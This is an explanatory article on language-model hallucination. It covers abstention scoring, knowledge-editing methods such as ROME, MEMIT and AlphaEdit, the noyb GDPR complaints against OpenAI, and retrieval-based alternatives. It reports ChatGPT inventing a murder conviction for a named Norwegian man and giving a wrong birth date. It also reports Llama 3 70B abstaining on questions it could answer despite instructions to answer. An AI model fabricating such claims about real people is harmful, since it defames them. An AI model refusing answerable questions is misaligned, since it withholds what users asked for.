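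Stating the rule can also help separate caution from ignorance. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 37% of the time on the plain questions and 46% when told always to answer. The contrast is greater between two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time, wrong 20.8% and gave no answer 63.2%, while o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8%. So o4-mini had the higher accuracy but made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told always to answer, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

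These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had been declining questions it was less likely to get right. When it had to answer them, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave when it could decline.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model that abstains more under a rule with a stated threshold may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested these effects separately on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions when the rule was worded as Kalai and colleagues wrote it. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold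 from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

A model that followed the rule, and whose confidence didn't depend on the threshold, would never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Yet every version Moon tested did this on some questions, and one version did it on 40% of them. Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

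Wording can matter a lot in larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked with GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases the researchers generated, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. An open-rubric test should therefore vary both the threshold and the wording, because either could cause a high abstention rate under a single prompt.

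Moon's results do not directly apply to the models in the *Nature* experiment, which are much larger and did respond to the threshold. But they are some evidence that stating the rule is not enough to make every model follow it.

### Unstated thresholds, unequal costs and hedged answers

People who ask a chatbot for a birthday don't usually say how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary test questions, which don't say either, are closer to real use in this respect. They reply that people guess more in exams than in everyday life, that accuracy tests leave models permanently in "exam mode", and that a test with a stated rule can reward both kinds of behaviour. This is a good reason to use open rubrics, but someone must still decide what a model should do when nobody states a rule. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer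 and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any confidence threshold between 0 and 100%.

The right threshold also depends on how serious an error would be. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but overstating the weight an elevator can carry is dangerous, and worse than understating it. When a test states the penalty for a wrong answer, the model doesn't have to judge the seriousness itself. A test could instead hide the penalties and vary them by subject, to measure how well the model makes that judgment. But its designers would have to put a number on each kind of harm, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is hard.

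Another objection is that a score with only three categories (right, wrong and abstained) can't record a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912, but I'm not sure". If a grader treats this like a flat "1912", expressing doubt doesn't improve the model's score. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme deliberately simple and would like to extend it to hedged language. This problem already affects the three-way score. In Moon's main test, a language-model grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those contained no abstention in their first sentence. A stricter grader would have counted many of them as attempts.

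A test can also grade a model's stated confidence, and Humanity's Last Exam reports such a measure alongside accuracy. This does not replace a penalty for errors, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

### What developers and leaderboards report in 2026

Some of the scoring has changed. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues cite as an example Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the company tested the model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes the net score as the key measure on three tests without web search. On one of them, Mythos Preview was right 60.1% of the time and unsure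 12.9% of the time, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33.

A new model can look better or worse than its predecessor depending on the measure. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy is higher, but its net score is slightly lower.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, has gone further by including hallucinations in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The current version of its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 questions. The test's own index runs from −100 to 100 and penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by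 all responses that were not correct.

The combined score discourages weak guesses even though accuracy has twice the weight. For example, if a model answers half the questions correctly and abstains on half of the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above about two-thirds. This incentive is limited to one test. A version of Humanity's Last Exam makes up another 10% of the index and still gives points only for right answers.

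Most of the researchers behind the proposal worked at OpenAI, but the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses different measures of hallucination. For conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, it reports how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The section contains no net score or abstention rate, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement over the previous model came from greater knowledge and how much from answering less. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the card did not give the number of test items in its internal hallucination benchmark.

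So penalties for wrong answers have mostly supplemented accuracy scores. Kalai and colleagues had argued in 2025 that a few extra tests would not be enough while the main ones still rewarded guessing.

### Separating incentives from missing ability

Accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but this does not prove that models guess for that reason. A model may also guess because it can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. In that case, rewarding abstention would make it withhold correct answers as readily as wrong ones.

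One could separate the explanations by further training two copies of the same pretrained model identically, except that only one loses points for errors. If incentives are the main cause, the penalized copy should give far fewer wrong answers, abstain mainly on questions it would have got wrong, and be about as accurate as the other copy when told to answer everything. If the model lacks the ability to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, the penalized copy will withhold about the same fraction of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

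GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were nearly equally accurate when they had to answer, but their error rates were very different when they could decline. This comparison is the best evidence in the *Nature* article for the incentive view. But they are different models, and the article does not trace GPT-5-mini's caution to a change in how OpenAI scored answers during training.

Moon came closer to a controlled test, using supervised examples instead of a penalty. He trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the open models, to answer only when an estimate of its chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. The examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered about 1% of questions and scored no better than if it had never answered. When asked to keep replies to a few words, it went back to answering more than 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose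 score at 75% rose from −0.054 to 0.088, though Moon ran this version only once.

A lack of information does not fully explain the failure on OLMo 3. Before any such training, Moon asked the 12 original models whether their answers were correct and used known results to convert their responses into probabilities. A program that applied a 50% threshold to these probabilities answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. When the choice was left to the models in the "I abstain" format, they answered only 7%. The models therefore had usable information about their own answers that their decisions did not reflect. However, the program did worse when Moon set it up on one collection of questions and used it on another.

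Moon also cites an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model that was told the penalty responded weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an outside threshold when the penalties were high. So a fixed level of caution seems easier to teach than the ability to adjust it on request. A fixed level might be enough for a chatbot whose users never state a threshold.

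## The view that single facts can be corrected in the weights

Abstaining does not help when a model has learned an answer well but the answer is wrong or out of date. A model trained before Friedrich Merz became chancellor of Germany may still answer "Olaf Scholz" with high confidence, and retraining it from scratch to change one name would cost far too much. Researchers have therefore developed knowledge editing, which changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. One approach builds on the idea that MLPs are key-value memories. If they are, researchers should be able to find the memory for a fact and overwrite it with a direct weight edit, which is a small computed change to a few weight matrices.

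The best-known case for this view comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In a demonstration on their project's website, they edited GPT-J with a single false statement, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model also placed the tower in Rome when prompted about travel from Berlin, and it suggested Roman sights when asked what was nearby. They take this as a sign that the edit changed a fact stored in the model and not just one sentence it can repeat. By their standard, an edit must carry over to other wordings and leave other facts unchanged. The second property is called locality, or specificity in most of the papers.

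### Finding a fact by causal tracing

To find out which parts of a model recall a fact, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
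3. In the restoration run, they use the corrupted input again but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues as usual. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that vector matters for recalling the fact.

The researchers repeated the restoration for every combination of token and layer, using 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from them.

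The researchers then tested the MLPs and attention separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the middle MLPs supply the information about the subject and attention passes it on, as Geva and colleagues also found a year later. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

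The pattern holds on average, but some names don't follow it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly mattered.

### Overwriting one association

Meng and colleagues then tested their conclusion with an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix, *W*, in one middle layer. In Geva and colleagues' account, *W* holds the values, one for each activation (the strength of a key's match). ROME instead treats the whole list of activations as a single key *k*, and the output *Wk* as its value.

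Suppose researchers want to edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. The new key, *k*\*, is the list of activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. The researchers find the new value, *v*\*, by searching for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

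It remains to find a matrix that maps *k*\* to *v*\* and otherwise changes as little as possible. Let the columns of *K* be the keys already stored and the columns of *V* their values. ROME assumes that training has made *WK* as close to *V* as possible, in the sense of least squares. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix *Ŵ* should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but under the condition that *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* exactly. The standard way to impose such a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, which adds one term:

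$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing *C* for *KK*<sup>⊤</sup> leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*<sup>⊤</sup>, and therefore *Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\*)<sup>⊤</sup>. The condition *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* then fixes Λ, and the result is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The vector *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the intended change in the output. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. Nobody has a list of the keys that a model stored during training, so the researchers estimate *C* from the model's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

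### Why an edit spills over

The same formula shows what happens to every other fact that uses the matrix. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the intended change that the other key's output also receives. For example, suppose keys have two dimensions, *C* is the identity matrix, and *k*\* = (1, 0). If a neighbouring subject has the key (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8)/1, or 0.6, so the neighbour's output moves by 0.6 of the change meant only for the edited subject. The output is unchanged only for a key at right angles to *k*\*, such as (0, 1).

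The simplest reason a weight edit spills over to other facts is that two keys in a network can match partially, for example by 60%, and similar subjects tend to have similar keys. An edit to one subject therefore also shifts the output for similar subjects, though their answers change only if the shift is large enough to make another token the most likely. A database update doesn't spill over because it changes only the row whose address matches exactly.

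The matrix *C* can reduce the damage by steering the edit away from directions that stored keys use heavily. If the sample behind *C* also contained nine copies of the neighbour's key, the neighbour would receive only about 0.09 of the change. But the key (0, 1), previously unaffected, would receive 0.64 of the change in the opposite direction. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which makes such conflicts much easier to avoid, but a model also has far more than three facts to keep separate.

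### The original results on CounterFact

An older test, zsRE, measured damage on randomly chosen facts and detected almost none, as one would expect if spillover mainly affects similar keys. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each replace a true fact with a false one. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original answer. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.

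An edit succeeds on the edited prompt or a paraphrase if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On a neighbour, it succeeds if the old answer remains more probable. The table shows the success rates from 2022, measured on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J.

| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
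| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning here means training one layer on the new statement until the model predicts it. This taught GPT-J the new fact perfectly, but the model failed on nearly 90% of the neighbourhood prompts because the edit also changed facts about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight may move, preserved the neighbouring facts but failed on about half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbourhood prompts, lowering GPT-J's neighbourhood score by only about four points.

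These results are strong evidence that the middle MLPs are a good place to intervene, but weaker evidence that an edited model is fit for use. The scores compare only two answers, so an edit can count as a success even when the model would give a third. The researchers also made one edit at a time, and these methods have done much worse in later tests with free-form answers or repeated edits. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text to be more consistent with the inserted fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

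Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to maintain a model. An edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" does not change its answer to "What is Seattle's iconic landmark?" They also warned that a successfully edited model still produces plausible claims that are likely to be false.

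### MEMIT and thousands of edits

Applying ROME repeatedly soon breaks down. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it worked well for up to 10 edits to GPT-J but was deteriorating by 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once. It drops ROME's requirement that each new pair fit exactly and instead minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together. If the columns of *K*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>1</sub> are the new keys and values, the change to the matrix is

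$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

*R* contains the intended changes, and *C*<sub>0</sub> corresponds to *C* in ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get. In the two-dimensional example, with *C*<sub>0</sub> equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the edited output by 0.5 times the intended change and the neighbour's output by 0.3 times the intended change. The edit is smaller, but the neighbour's output still moves 0.6 times as far as the edited subject's.

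MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because tracing had suggested that a range of MLPs recall a fact together. It first finds a vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then updates layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current layer 8 vector and that target, recomputes the activations, updates layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on up to layer 8. Each layer contributes roughly the same amount, so no single matrix has to change much.

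After 10,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% of edited prompts, 88.6% of paraphrases and 73.7% of neighbours, compared with 83.5% on neighbours before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. For small numbers of edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases, probably because it makes the new pair fit exactly.

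### AlphaEdit and protected keys

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, and the old ones can lose. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed to take the old facts out of the balance by allowing only changes that do not affect them. Let *K*<sub>0</sub> contain the keys to preserve. AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix *P*, which removes every component that would act on those keys. Since *PK*<sub>0</sub> = 0,

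$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the layer's output for every preserved key stays the same. To construct *P*, the method computes the eigenvectors of *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>⊤</sup> and keeps those with an eigenvalue of zero, which are the directions that no preserved key uses. The full update is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

where *K<sub>p</sub>* holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less, and the identity matrix *I* comes from a penalty on large changes.

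In the two-dimensional example, an edit that preserves the output for the neighbouring key (0.6, 0.8) can act only along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). Leaving aside the penalty on large changes, the edit can still give *k*\* the whole intended change. But the output for an unprotected third key, (0, 1), shifts by 0.75 of that change in the opposite direction. If that key were protected too, the two protected keys would span both dimensions and no edit would be possible.

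The same problem arises in a real model. Fang and colleagues estimate *K*<sub>0</sub> from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, far more than the number of dimensions in a key. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats any below 0.01 as zero. Preserved keys can still have small components in the corresponding directions, so an edit can shift their outputs slightly. The method protects facts outside the sample only to the extent that their keys resemble the sampled ones.

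After 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches, LLaMA 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. But even with AlphaEdit, the score on neighbours, which are related facts that the edits should leave unchanged, fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same figures in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

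Suresh and Hariharan also note that the guarantee depends on how a model is built. The method succeeded on 99.8% of edited prompts on Qwen2.5-3B, but only 45% on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They suspect the cause is a step in Gemma that rescales each MLP's output, because AlphaEdit relies on a change to the matrix passing straight into the sum of the layers.

### Whether the location of a fact matters

ROME and MEMIT choose which layers to edit from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. If a fact has a location, tracing that fact should show where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLPs, edited it with ROME at nine layers separately, and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer.

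Tracing was almost useless for predicting where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there. ROME and MEMIT also changed many facts whose strongest traces were well outside the layers these methods edit.

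ROME may have left little variation for tracing to explain, since its average score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they tried erasing or strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, so tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

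Hase and colleagues argue that information builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the original conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, but much harder to reconcile with the idea that an editor finds where a fact is stored and replaces it there. They do not dismiss tracing altogether, since it correctly identified the last token of the subject as the best place to intervene.

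Two researchers from the ROME and MEMIT teams responded to this challenge in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), which studies a language model with a different design and no separate MLPs. They agreed that ROME works across a wide range of layers, but found that location still matters. For two of the three matrices they edited, performance on paraphrases dropped after about layer 43 of 64, which fits their tracing experiments. This supports tracing as a rough guide to a region of the network, but doesn't answer Hase and colleagues' question of whether tracing can distinguish one fact's best layer from another's.

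Newer work gives more reason to doubt that single facts can be corrected in the weights. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for one wording of the prompt, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. These are only a few examples, but tracing is not much help in choosing where to edit if the result changes with the wording. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to the early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, but the best layers for each differed slightly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying out edits.

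Another response is that causal tracing finds the wrong part of the process. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a subject's attributes from those that later extract the answer. Its measurements suggest that edits guided by causal tracing change a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup components, which would make the edits less robust. If so, knowing where a model looks up a fact may still be useful, but finding the location requires a better method than causal tracing.

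If an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it, the old answer should still be in the model. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that they could often recover it without knowing which fact ROME had changed. They split an edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces and removed the largest few, assuming that an edit must be unusually strong to override the original fact. With the best setting for each model, this restored the original next token for 94% of edits to GPT-2 XL, 80% to GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B, and 63% to Qwen2.5 7B.

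## The view that facts belong outside the weights

If a correction only overrides the old answer, the old answer can come back. Some researchers therefore want to keep facts out of the weights. The model would interpret the question and write the reply, while a separate store, such as a database or a collection of documents, would supply the facts. This requires retrieval, or fetching text or records from the store and giving them to the model with the question.

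The main argument for keeping facts outside the weights is that people can list, trace and correct the entries in a store one by one, as they can in Wikidata. A lookup can also come back empty, which gives the model a reason to abstain that doesn't depend on its confidence. A birthday that appears in one record is as easy to look up as a capital city, so rare facts aren't a special problem.

A model that looks facts up can also be much smaller. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained versions of Qwen3 to query YAGO, a public database of 109 million facts. The models learned to use 99 relations instead of memorizing the facts. On questions about little-known subjects, a KARLA model with 0.6 billion weights was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for an unaided Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The researchers had replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia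 titles, so lookups would probably fail more often in ordinary use.

### The noyb complaints against OpenAI

Under EU data protection law, it can matter a great deal whether a company stores a fact in a database row or in a model's weights. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organization, filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. OpenAI said it could block data on prompts such as his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

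Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors in their data corrected. A company that stores a birth date in a database can comply by changing one entry. It is less clear what counts as a reasonable step when the birth date is stored in a model's weights, where there is no entry to change.

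The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received 21 years in prison. It correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. In the complaint, noyb (2025) asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine.

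By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about a person. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the chatbot has stopped repeating the murder story. In a response reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version without online search. But noyb objects that the false information may still be in the model, and argues that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users.

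The two complaints involve several remedies that are easy to confuse:

| Remedy | What it changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the output | Which answers reach the user | The weights, including whatever produces the false answer |
| Editing or fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Traces of the old answer, and damage to other facts |
| Retraining from scratch | All of the weights | A tendency to guess |
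| Retrieval | The text that the model receives with the question | The weights, which matter if the search fails or the model ignores the result |

noyb suggests that only retraining the entire model could make Holmen certain that the story is gone. Even that may be too optimistic. If no training document ever linked him to a murder, there is nothing to remove from the data, and a newly trained model could invent another story. The same is true of a birth date that the model guessed.

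Both cases were still open in autumn 2026, so regulators had not yet ruled on whether blocking an answer, or covering it with search results, satisfies the duty of accuracy. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, its record of the first case, shows that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction. The complaint reached a unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025. The Irish commission has also led the Norwegian case since June 2025, and noyb still listed that case as pending in November 2026.

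### One question in a retrieval system

Suppose someone asks who the chancellor of Germany is, and the model dates from before Friedrich Merz took office. A typical retrieval system handles the question in five steps:

1. The model or the surrounding software decides whether to search.
2. It turns the question into a query, either search terms or a pair such as (Germany, head of government).
3. The store returns the matching record or passages, or nothing.
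4. The software adds the result to the prompt.
5. The model generates an answer from the whole prompt.

A correction takes effect at step 3. Once an editor has entered Merz's name, every later query returns it, and the model doesn't need retraining. But the weights still affect the other steps. The model may skip the search or send a query that finds the wrong record. At step 5, the computation that used to produce "Olaf Scholz" still runs. The retrieved text raises the score for "Merz", but "Scholz" may still score higher.

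Crespin and colleagues measured how often this kind of override happens. They took 400 subjects from YAGO and replaced all the facts about each one with those of another subject of the same type, so that Paris, for example, might have London's population and area. They then asked 1,072 questions based on the altered database. When they put the subject's altered records in the prompt of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, it gave the new answer 87.3% of the time, but sometimes gave the answer it had memorized instead. For the most famous quarter of subjects, it gave the new answer 77.8% of the time.

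KARLA, the researchers' own system, gave the new answer 96.1% of the time, and 95.6% for the most famous subjects. KARLA leaves the model less opportunity to override a record. When the model is about to state a fact, it writes a special token for the relation, such as population, followed by the subject. The software then pauses the model, finds the subject in the database and pastes the value into the text. Most errors came from choosing the wrong relation or finding the wrong subject. Models fine-tuned on the altered facts needed hundreds of training steps to reach acceptable accuracy.

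When a lookup returns nothing, however, KARLA continues from memory rather than abstaining. The researchers taught it to do this by replacing 10% of the lookup results with a failure signal during training. The software can show which values came from the database, so a careful user could distrust the rest. But a developer who wants the model to say "I don't know" when no record exists has to train it to do that as well.

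### When the source and the weights disagree

In the KARLA experiment, the model's only guidance on using the records was a prompt. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* that training can make ordinary retrieval more reliable. They asked each model every question ten times without a source. They counted a question as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if none were. They then added a passage that either contained an answer or was no help. For known questions, the answer in the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

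The researchers instructed the models to reply "unanswerable" only if the passage was unhelpful and they could not answer the question without it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B responded as the researchers wanted, averaged over two collections of questions. The last column is for a copy they fine-tuned on 4,000 examples of such situations from the same two collections.

| Situation | Desired response | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
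|---|---|---|---|
| Known, passage contradicts memory | The passage's answer | 45.4% | 84.9% |
| Unknown, passage has the answer | The passage's answer | 55.5% | 77.3% |
| Known, passage is no help | The answer from memory | 67.3% | 76.7% |
| Unknown, passage is no help | Abstain | 49.7% | 59.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave its memorized answer in 39% of the conflicts. Fine-tuning cut this to 11%, so training the model to follow records might eliminate much of the override that Crespin and colleagues observed.

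The third row shows that an unhelpful passage can also stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise get right. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, abstained on 43.3% of such questions when prompted but not fine-tuned. Someone who wants every answer to have a source might welcome this caution, but the instructions called for an answer. The model seems to have based its decision mainly on the passage and much less on what it could recall. Fine-tuning did not reliably fix this. On five other collections of questions, Llama 3 8B abstained more after fine-tuning, so the share of known questions it answered correctly fell from 75.4% to 67.2%.

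To create the conflicts in the first row of the table, Kim and colleagues took a passage with the right answer and had a language model replace that answer with a different one. They then treated the altered passage as true, as if the world had changed, so a model that gave the right answer from memory was marked wrong. Overriding a source is harmful if an editor has just corrected it but useful if someone has just vandalized it, and a model that sees only the text may not be able to distinguish the two cases.

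### Training models to memorize less

Another way to prevent such conflicts is to keep the facts out of the weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, distinguish common knowledge, which a model should learn, from specific facts, which it should look up. Knowing that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere also helps a model with sentences about other people, but learning his date of birth or his mother's name helps with little else.

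To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the specific facts in 1,000 documents. They used these to train a smaller model, which marked the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts and a version of the text with a lookup in front of each marked fact. They then trained new models on this text with one change to the usual loss:

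$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The factor *m<sub>t</sub>* is 0 for tokens that a lookup returned and 1 for all others. The loss therefore doesn't train the model to predict "August 15th, 1769", but it does train the model to look up Napoleon's birth date and to continue sensibly after the answer. KARLA uses the same kind of loss to adapt a pretrained model.

The lookup model with 382 million weights wrote biographies in which a reference source supported 31.9% of the claims. A standard model of the same size, trained on the same text, reached 14.0%, and the much larger LLaMA 2 7B reached 34.0%. The lookup models did about as well as the standard ones on five tests of general language understanding.

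Deletion worked especially well. In a test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed the database rows that covered 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never seen those facts, and performance on other questions did not get worse. The best competing method, which changes the weights to make a model forget, reduced the model's general performance.

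Some facts still remained in the weights, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. With the database switched off, the 382-million-weight model completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for the standard model. Lookups can also fail because the software accepts approximate matches, and the automatic marking left errors in the database. Ordinary retrieval of whole Wikipedia articles worked better than lookups for completing statements (75.8% to 58.7% in a comparison with slightly smaller models) but worse for biographies.

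Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further by removing names from the training text. Their software replaced each name with a placeholder such as PERSON184, which stayed the same within a document but changed between documents. A model can learn from such text that people are born in places, but not who was born where. When the model is used, the software replaces the names in the question and its sources with placeholders, then puts the real names back into the answer. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether names were replaced, on up to 20 billion tokens, and fine-tuned both models in each pair on every test.

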